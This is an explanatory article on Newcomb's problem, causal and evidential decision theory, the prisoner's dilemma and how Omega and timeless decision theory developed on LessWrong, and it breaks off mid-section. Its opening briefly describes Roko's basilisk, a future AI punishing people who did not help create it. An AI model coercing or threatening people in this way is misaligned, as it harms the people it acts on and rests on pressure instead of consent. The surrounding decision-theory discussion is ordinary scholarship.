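# The Basilisk, Omega and acausal cooperation: how decision-theoretic thought experiments became a reference vocabulary in rationalist communities

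## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the community that took them up

Roko's basilisk, Omega and acausal trade took shape on and around LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that opened in 2009. Omega is an imaginary superintelligence that predicts people's choices almost without error. Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a model of the other. Roko's basilisk, named after the forum user who posted it in July 2010, is an argument that a future AI would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did not help to create it.

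All three depend on the disputed claim that a choice can matter through its correlation with something it does not cause, such as a prediction somebody has already made. Philosophers had argued over that claim for forty years before the forum existed, mostly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Nozick's two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in 1969 published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the essay that made it famous.

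Nozick asks the reader to imagine a Being whose predictions you have very good reason to trust. It has correctly predicted your choices many times, as well as other people's choices in this same situation. You face two boxes and may take both or only Box 2. Box 1 holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. The Being put the million in Box 2 if it predicted that you would take only that box. It left Box 2 empty if it predicted that you would take both or flip a coin to decide. You know all of this, and the contents of Box 2 are set before you choose.

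| | Million in Box 2 | Box 2 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Nozick gave no number for the Being's accuracy. Later versions often do, and many, including the one in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), make the first box transparent, so you can see the $1,000 you would leave behind.

The argument for taking both boxes is that Box 2 is already full or already empty, and in either case taking both (the upper row of the table) pays $1,000 more. An act dominates its rival if it does better in every possible state of the world, and choosing a dominated act seems to waste money.

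The case for taking one box starts from the Being's record. Let q be the probability that its prediction is correct. Taking only Box 2 is then worth 1,000,000q on average. Taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), because the million is there only if the Being made a mistake. One box is the better bet when 2,000,000q exceeds 1,001,000, so q must exceed 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin would do. At 99% accuracy the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000. (The threshold assumes that a person values each extra dollar equally; otherwise it moves.)

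The clash does not come from an arithmetic error. If the columns are instead labelled "predicted correctly" and "predicted incorrectly", the same four sums are rearranged, so that taking both boxes pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and taking one box pays $1,000,000 or nothing. Neither choice is better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Anyone who uses it has to explain why the columns should be "full" and "empty".

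Nozick took up that question in a reply to readers of *Scientific American*, which makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Many readers had proposed that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the acts don't change the probabilities of the states. Nozick had formulated the same rule in his original essay but dropped it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S, but not T, carried a gene that causes a painful disease, fatal in the middle thirties, and also a tendency towards scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be happier as an academic whether or not he dies young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because scholars are more likely to carry the gene. His choice of career is evidence about who his father is, but it cannot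 change that. On Nozick's view, dominance fails only where the act influences the state, and taking one box does not influence what the Being did yesterday.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because the man's liking for academic life should already tell him most of what his choice would tell him about the gene, a weakness Nozick conceded. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the Being's prediction tracks the choice itself, including any last-minute change of mind. Nozick also held that pointing to a similar easy case is not enough to settle a hard one; whoever offers the parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear. He asked the same of one-boxers, including a reader who thought the problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open.

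### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have since turned the two arguments into general theories of rational choice. In both, you score an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding the results. The theories differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that says to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers weight each state S by its probability given the act A:

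value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S holds. Taking one box makes it very probable that the million is there, so by the calculation with q above, the evidential theorist takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that says to choose the act with the best expected effects. Its followers weight outcomes by the probabilities of different hypotheses K about what depends causally on what, and they do not let the act itself shift those probabilities:

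value of A = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses: the million is there whatever I do, or it is missing whatever I do. If I give the first probability p, the expected value is $1,000,000p for taking one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the Being's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

Causal theorists agree that one-boxing would be good news. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) describes the distinction that the philosopher James Joyce drew in 1999 between an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, and its "efficacy", its value as a cause of good results. Joyce thinks that people feel torn over the boxes because auspiciousness favours one-boxing and efficacy favours two-boxing, and that they should always choose what to do by efficacy. Richard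 Jeffrey, whose 1965 book is the classic statement of the evidential view, saw no such gap, since he held that a deliberating agent "makes the news".

One-boxers reply that people who take one box tend to walk away rich, while people who take two tend to walk away poor, and that it is better to be rich. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work from the LessWrong community, gives this argument in its simplest form. Two-boxers answer that the Being has chosen to reward an irrational disposition, which is regrettable but gives nobody a reason to give up $1,000 once the boxes are closed.

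Several readers who wrote to Gardner said that they would try to become one-boxers if the Being had not yet made its prediction, and would take both boxes if it had. Causal decision theorists agree, because your character is one of the causes of the prediction, so changing it can help only before the prediction is made. Much of what LessWrong later added to the subject, including its timeless, updateless and functional decision theories, began from dissatisfaction with this change of strategy.

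### How people divide

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice polled professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem. In 2009, 292 of 931 respondents (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 198 (21.3%) towards one, and 441 (47.4%) gave another answer or none, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*. For 2020, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 39.03% for two boxes, 31.19% for one and 30.81% for other answers, among 1,071 respondents.

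Both camps appear to have grown mostly because the 2009 and 2020 percentages were calculated differently. The 2009 percentages include everyone who returned the survey, while the 2020 percentages exclude 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among philosophers who took a side, about 40% were one-boxers in 2009 and 44% in 2020, but the two surveys also covered different populations, and PhilPapers warns against comparing them directly.

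Specialists are much less evenly split. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, broke the answers down by field and found that 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The post's author, a firm one-boxer, called the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". With only 48 respondents the percentages are imprecise, but a majority that large is unlikely to be due to chance. How much it supports two-boxing is open to dispute, because decision theorists know the arguments best but have also spent their careers in a field where CDT is the prevailing view.

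Outside philosophy, most people long seemed to be one-boxers. Nozick counted 89 one-boxers and 37 two-boxers in the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, and Greene and colleagues cite a fuller tally along with two small laboratory studies. They then ran two experiments, with opposite results.

| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
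| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| Greene and colleagues, experiment 1 | 99 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Greene and colleagues, experiment 2 | 92 | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Philosophers, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Greene and colleagues made three changes between their two experiments. They added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers its information beforehand, which makes backward causation a less natural reading. They asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right. They also recruited from a different website. They suspect that the comprehension questions accounted for most of the difference in results, and that many one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation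 as a causal link. The experiments cannot confirm this because all three changes were made at once. In both experiments, the researchers also had to exclude more than two thirds of the people they recruited. A safer conclusion is that untrained intuition about the boxes depends heavily on the wording.

In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers also said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000, which is awkward for Joyce's account. The distinction between news and efficacy may justify two-boxing, but ordinary two-boxers do not seem to use it to reach their choice.

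### The prisoner's dilemma, with strangers and with copies

Perfect predictors are hard to come by. People who reason alike are common, and they raise the same question in a game that two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, discovered in 1950. Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma, as Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounts. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, used in his *Scientific American* column, the game looks like this:

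| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $5 | $1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so it dominates. Two players who follow that reasoning get $1 each, while two who cooperate get $3 each.

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in an identical room, thinking the same thoughts. You will both make the same choice, so only two cells of the table are possible, and the one where you both cooperate is better. An evidential theorist therefore cooperates, but a causal theorist still defects, because nothing you do in your room affects the other. David Lewis made the connection to Newcomb's problem explicit in his 1979 paper "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem". Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points, and extended the idea to a universe with two matching halves, where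 someone who wants a bird killed in the far half need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. Leslie granted that this was not true causation, but held that it was just as good for getting things done.

Real opponents fall somewhere between a copy and a stranger. If q is the probability that the other player's choice matches yours, whichever you choose, then under evidential decision theory cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better only when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This requires a much stronger correlation than Newcomb's problem does, because there the prize for taking one box is a thousand times the sum you give up.

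Hofstadter believed that reason alone could supply the correlation. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he compared the dilemma to long division. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. He argued that if the dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player will find it, so either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect. Each prefers that all cooperate, so each cooperates. Hofstadter called players who reason this way "superrational". The definition is recursive, because a superrational player takes into account that the others are superrational and are taking the same thing into account.

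He tested the idea on twenty friends. Each was to send him a single letter, C or D, which would count as that person's move against all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected. He stressed in his letter to them that they were all about equally bright and that they were not to consult one another. The fourteen who defected got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15.

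Their explanations disappointed Hofstadter as much as the count did. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner defected, remarking that the problem was like Newcomb's paradox. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had chosen for the wrong reasons. A player who cooperated because "everyone will choose as I do" would have been mistaken, and the mistake would have cost $24, since defecting instead would have raised a cooperator's winnings from $15 to $39. The argument may hold among players who all accept it, but Hofstadter's twenty clever friends did not all accept it.

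A variant by the mathematician Robert Wolf shows how fragile the arrangement is. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought refraining was obvious, but Wolf said he would push. If the nineteen others decide independently, each must be at least 89% likely to refrain before refraining is the better bet. Similarity between the players works against cooperation here, because doubt grows in the way Hofstadter described. If you waver slightly, you infer that others like you are wavering too, and that gives you a better reason to push.

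Superrational players need not all perform the same act. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but the prize is awarded only if exactly one of them does. His solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if it lands on one particular face, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. A player who rolls badly could still send the telegram, but Hofstadter argued that anyone who would do so never really decided to abide by the die. He was treating the player's choice as a choice of policy, a full plan for every possible observation, and asking the player to stick to it even when a different act, taken alone, looks better.

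Game theorists did not adopt superrationality. In a 2006 thread titled *Superrationality* on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change, one participant considered this strong evidence against the idea. The participant argued that "we'd know about it by now" if the logic were sound, but Hofstadter had failed to persuade his own friends and no expert was using the idea twenty years later.

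### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November of that year the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, began a group blog on human rationality called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's essays there, which readers call the Sequences, covered probability theory, cognitive bias and the dangers of AI. In February 2009 he moved them to a new community site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted on posts. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It studied the prospect of machines more intelligent than people and how to make them safe, a concern that many LessWrong regulars shared.

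To people who expected an AI to rewrite its own program, Newcomb's problem was a practical matter. Suppose a program follows CDT, and a predictor will inspect its code tonight and offer it the boxes tomorrow. Because the code will affect the prediction, the program should, under CDT, rewrite itself now to take a single box. If the inspection took place yesterday, it should leave its two-boxing code alone. A designer who starts with CDT may therefore end up with a program that no longer follows it and treats two identical offers differently depending on when the predictor looked. The thought experiments are also less fanciful for software, because anyone can copy a program exactly, and one program can read another's code and work out what it will do.

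A defender of two-boxing can accept all of this. It may be rational to build, or become, an agent that will later act irrationally, just as it may be rational to work on your character before the Being arrives. The philosophers had mostly asked which act is rational once the boxes are closed, while Yudkowsky's circle wanted to know what kind of agent to build. That difference explains only part of the gap between the decision theorists' 73% and the forum's confidence in one box, since many on LessWrong also held that one-boxing is itself the rational act.

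The designers of such an AI would also have to give it a goal. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV): the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. These wishes are "extrapolated" from the ones people have now, and the AI acts where they are "coherent", meaning where they agree. CEV leaves open how an agent with that goal should reason about predictors and copies of itself. Two machines with the same benevolent goal could still choose differently in Newcomb's problem if one followed CDT and the other EDT.

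## How Newcomb's predictor became Omega, 2008–2009

In January 2008, a year before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky defended one-boxing in the Overcoming Bias post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. His predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy. Omega sets down Newcomb's two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing, then flies away. It has predicted correctly in all 100 games that people have watched.

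Yudkowsky had been using the name Omega for at least eleven years. Yudkowsky (1996) told the story with Omega in *A New Paradox*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, and suggested the same record of 100 successes. He wrote there that Omega was "customarily spoken of" as a superbeing from another planet. He may have taken the name from somebody else, or he may only have been renaming Nozick's Being, which Nozick invited readers to picture as a graduate student from another planet. Yudkowsky laid out the arguments for both choices but didn't pick one. He noted, in favor of taking both boxes, that a friend who looked inside would want you to take both, whatever the friend saw.

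### Why rational agents should win

By 2008 he favoured one-boxing. He argued from the principle that "Rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever you value, including other people's happiness if you value that. In his view, someone who calls two-boxing reasonable while expecting to lose by it has misunderstood the word "reasonable". He proposed looking at which agents leave with the most money, developing a theory of how they choose, and using that theory to decide what is reasonable.

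Two-boxers answer that Omega rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky agreed that a superbeing could favour certain people. It could pay only people with a certain gene, or only people who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, and pay nothing to someone who picks the same option for another reason. But Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they decide.

He therefore thought that a two-boxer who looks at the millionaires envies only their choice, and his definition of rationality included never envying someone for a choice alone. You can envy a person's genes because you can't get them by deciding to, but he said you should "do the act you envy" because that choice is open to you.

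Yudkowsky also argued from his own field, self-modifying AI. An agent precommits when it binds itself to an act that it would otherwise not want to carry out later. An AI that can edit its own code can do this easily. For example, a CDT program can make itself a one-boxer before Omega arrives. Yudkowsky then considered an AI that expects Newcomblike problems, in which its choice is correlated with something it does not cause, but does not know what form they will take. It would have to give itself a disposition that does well in such problems generally. He said that he had worked out a theory of that disposition but wrote too slowly to publish it, and he conceded that his post was not a conclusive criticism of CDT.

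The post also quotes a long reply to one-boxers from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist puts $1 million into the accounts of people he expects to refuse $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets the million, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because a refuser would have had a million waiting for her. In saying so, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene gave up $1,000 when she could have had $1,001,000, while Rachel took the most she could have had.

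Yudkowsky and Joyce disagree about what counts as an option. Joyce treats the money in the account as part of the situation in which Rachel chooses, while Yudkowsky counts it among the results of her choice, because the psychologist responds only to that choice. Each description seems natural to someone who already accepts the theory behind it. Joyce shows that Rachel does not contradict herself. Yudkowsky shows that she is not much like a person with the wrong genes, and that anyone designing an agent in advance would rather build Irene. Neither argument settles what Rachel should do once the psychologist has made his deposit.

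David Lewis, a two-boxer, had reached a similar verdict on the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" in his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* He held that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", and he hoped to show that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people on anybody's definition of irrationality. He found that this fails for EDT. If the predictor announces a million for whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns, and people believe him, that choice becomes excellent news and EDT no longer condemns it. Evidential theorists therefore never expect the rational choice to leave them poorer, while causal theorists sometimes must expect it to. Lewis called the result a standoff.

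### When money is evidence of rationality

More recent causal theorists have asked when a player's wealth is evidence of a good decision. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, compares Omega's game with one called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players happen to take one box and the others take both, the one-boxers get rich even though each of them gives up $1,000. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan. Like blue eyes, the neural property it detects determines which players have a chance at the million.

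Yudkowsky would say that eye colour has nothing to do with how you choose, whereas the scan matters only because it reveals your choice. A causal theorist can reply that the scan happened yesterday, so you can't change its result today any more than you can change your eye colour.

Wells also describes a game in which evidential theorists end up poorer although everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, although buying gains you nothing. A predictor has already forecast your choice. He turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects you to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expects you to buy it. In all other cases he tosses a coin to set the light. Looking at the light is free, but deciding without looking costs $2,000.

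If the predictor never errs, EDT gives these values to someone who looks:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential theorist who looks will therefore buy the box in either case. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

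This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's slogan. Someone who only wanted to leave with the most money would plan to take the box for free whatever the light showed, as the causal theorist does. Winning in Yudkowsky's sense requires a theory that agrees with EDT about Omega's boxes and with CDT about this box.

It also requires some limit on which games count. In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, one user proposed that a game is fair if the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on the program that produces the decision. Another user described an Omega that offers $1 or a second prize, which is worth $100 to agents who behaved differently from the best possible decision-maker in an earlier test and at most $2 to everyone else. The best decision-maker is bound to do badly in this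 game, although Omega never looks at its code. The first user replied that a fair payoff should depend only on the decision in the problem at hand. That restriction preserves the idea of a best theory but excludes some games that an agent might really meet.

### What Omega removes from a problem

On LessWrong, "Omega" became shorthand for a set of assumptions. A half-joking description on the site calls it an "alien philosopher-troll" and lists its habits. Omega never lies about the rules, so you needn't suspect a trick. It meets each person only once, so building a reputation gains you nothing. It uses neither time travel nor mind control, so the prediction is ordinary computation and the choice is still yours. It also makes sure that its models of people have no experiences. Otherwise you might wonder whether you were one of the models. Even a causal decision theorist would then have a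 reason to take one box, because a model's choice causes the prediction.

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My Fundamental Question About Omega*, explained that Omega's purpose is to "factor out considerations of uncertainty". Physics teachers similarly use frictionless pulleys to leave friction out of a problem.

Critics have suspected from the beginning that the puzzle depends too heavily on its assumptions. Two days after the 1996 message, Richard Brodie (1996), in *RE: A New Paradox*, found it more interesting that people so readily accept a being with such powers when no experiment has ever found one. Someone who doesn't accept it may take both boxes as a bet against Omega, without holding any view about causal decision theory. Some commenters on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a later LessWrong post, thought such disbelief explained much of the two-boxing in polls. It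 cannot explain two-boxing among academic decision theorists, most of whom take both boxes even though they grant that you can't fool the predictor.

Benford (2010), a friend and co-author of Newcomb's, and David Wolpert make a more technical complaint. They argue that the two recommendations rest on different Bayes nets, diagrams of which quantities depend on which, so the story is underspecified and each side is solving a different problem. Yudkowsky's version leaves less room for this objection. In it, your state of mind before Omega left can cause both the prediction and your choice, so the two can be strongly correlated without any backward causation. People who agree on that diagram still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Newcomb himself was not much troubled by the puzzle. According to Benford, he asked "why fight a God-like being?" and said he would take only the opaque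 box.

### Seeing the money before choosing

With a small change to the game, EDT no longer recommends one-boxing. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts in the million if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. A causal theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, as before. An evidential theorist now does the same, because the million is already visible and leaving the $1,000 behind is no longer evidence that it is there. Omega can foresee this, so followers of either theory will almost always find the million missing and go home with $1,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 behind get the million.

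The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers among his students reasoned as evidential theorists. They said that committing to one box makes the million likely, and after some discussion many agreed that the same argument works for transparent boxes. Schwarz thinks comparing winnings is relevant only when everyone faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT may order from a five-star menu while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread, and the better meals are no evidence for CDT. Transparent boxes make the inequality visible, since one player is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and another between nothing and $1,000.

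Evidential theorists have an awkward problem too. Wells describes a game called Viewcomb, which uses Newcomb's usual boxes but lets players either look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential theorist knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, so she expects to find the opaque box empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, looking is worth $101,000 to her and choosing blind is worth $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid seeing free information.

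Transparent boxes also make it important whether Omega is perfect or only very good. An older reference entry, LessWrong's *Omega*, has its predictions come true "almost certainly" and compares it to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. A later LessWrong entry allows for both kinds of Omega, and notes that perfect prediction can leave some counterfactuals undefined. (A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen in circumstances that do not arise.)

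If Omega is infallible, a committed two-boxer will never see a full box. Yet before deciding whether to fill the box, Omega has to predict what she would do if she saw it full, which is a situation that cannot occur. *Is Omega Impossible?*, another LessWrong post, raised the broader worry that an infallible Omega may be a contradiction in terms.

The same difficulty arises when Omega announces its prediction. In *My Fundamental Question About Omega*, the user MrHen imagined Omega telling you it had predicted that you would give it $5. He concluded that you would pay, since Omega is never wrong. Yudkowsky replied that your reaction to a prediction determines which predictions you will hear. If you would refuse to pay, a truthful and accurate Omega never tells you that it predicted you would.

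A fallible Omega avoids most of this trouble. If it errs once in a hundred games, a two-boxer occasionally faces a full box, so it makes sense to ask what she would do. She averages $11,000 a game, while a player who takes only that box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, averages $990,010. None of the arguments for one-boxing requires a perfect predictor, and the transparent version is clearer with a fallible one.

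### Parfit's hitchhiker and the counterfactual mugging

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves no superintelligence. You are dying in a desert. A selfish driver who reads faces very well will take you to town only if he believes you will pay him $100 when you get there. Once you are in town, paying him gains you nothing. A causal theorist would keep the money, and so would an evidential theorist, who would already know that the driver had rescued her. The driver sees this in their faces and leaves them both to die, though he would rescue someone who keeps their word, for whatever reason. Either theorist would sign a binding contract in the desert, but none is available.

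Vladimir Nesov went further in "Counterfactual Mugging", posted on 19 March 2009, a few weeks after LessWrong opened. In the thought experiment, Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which fell tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had fallen heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

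Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth $0. After the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* explains that causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse. Paying now cannot cause the coin to have landed heads and is not evidence that it did.

| Problem | What you know when you choose | CDT | EDT | Best plan made in advance |
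|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Nothing about the contents | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, transparent boxes | The million is there | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | You are safe in town | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin fell tails | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

The last column describes a policy that a causal or evidential theorist would also adopt if she could bind herself early enough. But the rows differ in who benefits from keeping to it. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the sort of person who pays, whereas the person who pays Omega is $100 poorer and the benefit goes to a version of her who saw heads. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an entry on Nesov's case, therefore calls it "mixed-upside", unlike Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker.

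According to LessWrong, Nesov pointed out that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be taken as advice not to pay. Yudkowsky suggested imagining that Omega makes such offers regularly, and most people say they would pay in that case. But repeating the offer changes the problem, because paying today can help win $10,000 on a later toss, so a causal decision theorist would pay too.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up by a user who favoured paying, said that Nesov had stirred up the "biggest hornet's nest" ever seen on LessWrong. It asked why the calculation should still give each outcome a probability of 0.5 once you know that the coin fell tails. Under ordinary probability theory, you replace the 0.5 for tails with 1 when you learn the result. Anyone who pays accepts that the coin fell tails but still uses the original odds to choose. That may be the right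 way for an agent to decide, but Nesov's arithmetic, which was never in dispute, does not prove it.

Whether to plan on paying Omega also depends on which predictor you expect to meet. Suppose that a second predictor, as honest as Omega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If p is the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of Omega, a plan to pay is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Nesov's story avoids this question because you have already met Omega, but someone deciding in advance what sort of agent to be doesn't know which predictor they will meet.

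### How LessWrong came to take one box

In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 726 of 1,183 respondents (61.4%) chose one box in the original problem and 78 (6.6%) chose two. The others were unsure, did not understand the problem or gave no answer. Among those who took a side, 90% chose one box, compared with about 40% of the philosophers polled in 2009.

A one-boxer who was uneasy about disagreeing with the experts wrote *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, the 2013 post that reported these figures. Of the three patterns in its title, only LessWrong's majority for one-boxing is a large effect, and the other two are weak. Of 217 philosophy undergraduates, 40 favoured one box and 35 favoured two, which is nearly a tie. In the survey of philosophers, atheists leaned towards two boxes and theists towards one, but the correlation was only 0.125, so belief in God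 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers.

The post's author had wondered whether LessWrong users were one-boxing as a hedge. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing gains $979,000 by the evidential calculation and loses $1,000 by the causal one. Even a 1 in 900 chance that the evidential calculation is right would justify taking one box, provided that a dollar counts equally under both theories. But when the author polled users, a majority were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, so they were not hedging.

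Commenters offered other explanations. Some credited Yudkowsky's talk of winning, which most philosophers had never read. One had thought the problem was a contrived trick to punish CDT until he considered AIs that could simulate him accurately. He also argued that two-boxing appeals to people who pride themselves on being rational, because they can tell themselves that they are losing only because they reason well. That might fit atheists and philosophers, but it fits LessWrong badly, since few groups take more pride in being rational. The author pointed out that nearly everything on the site about decision theory had argued for or assumed one-boxing, and suspected that academic two-boxers could have shifted opinion if they had posted there.

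Selection is harder to rule out. One user who had not met the problem through Yudkowsky still found one-boxing obvious, and guessed that many of those who stayed on the site had a similar experience. A commenter suggested testing people who resembled LessWrong's readers but had not read about the problem there. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* describes something close to that test. The decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein had collected every poll they could find, and some groups that resembled LessWrong's readers also heavily favoured one box. The post leaves open whether LessWrong had influenced those groups or whether such people tend to take one box anyway.

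## Decision theories built to win Omega's games

Someone who plans ahead would choose to pay Parfit's driver and to pay Omega, but followers of causal and evidential decision theory keep their money when the time comes to pay. In 2009, LessWrong users began publishing theories under which an agent would follow the best advance plan without a contract to enforce it.

Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that he had such a theory, and forum users were soon discussing it as timeless decision theory (TDT), although he had not published it. A user named Wei Dai gave up waiting and posted his own theory on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. One commenter on his post asked what people who used the term "TDT" so confidently thought it meant. Yudkowsky posted a summary of TDT within a week.

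### Timeless decision theory

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) starts from the idea that a choice is the output of a computation, which may also be running somewhere else. He imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You know how each machine is built, but you haven't worked out the answer. Under the usual rules for causal diagrams, once you know the full starting state of two separate machines, observing one should give you no further information about the other. Yet if you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you know the Venus calculator shows the same number. Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram needs another node, for the answer to 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display.

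TDT adds a node of this kind for your own decision. In Newcomb's problem the diagram has two branches:

output of your decision computation → Omega's prediction → contents of the opaque box → your winnings

output of your decision computation → your act → your winnings

To compare two acts, you set the first node to each of them in turn, follow the arrows and recalculate whatever lies downstream. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this "surgery" on diagrams to work out the effects of causes. A causal theorist performs it on the act, which leaves the prediction alone. Under TDT you perform it on the computation, so the prediction changes too:

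value of A = Σ P(this computation yields A □→ O | everything else you know) × u(O)

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow", and O is an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, TDT's formula gives each choice the same value as EDT does, so an agent using TDT takes one box.

TDT and EDT recommend different actions when an action is correlated with an outcome but the correlation does not depend on your reasoning. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, although chewing gum itself protects the throat.

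| Chance of dying from an abscess | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Without the gene | 8% | 11% |

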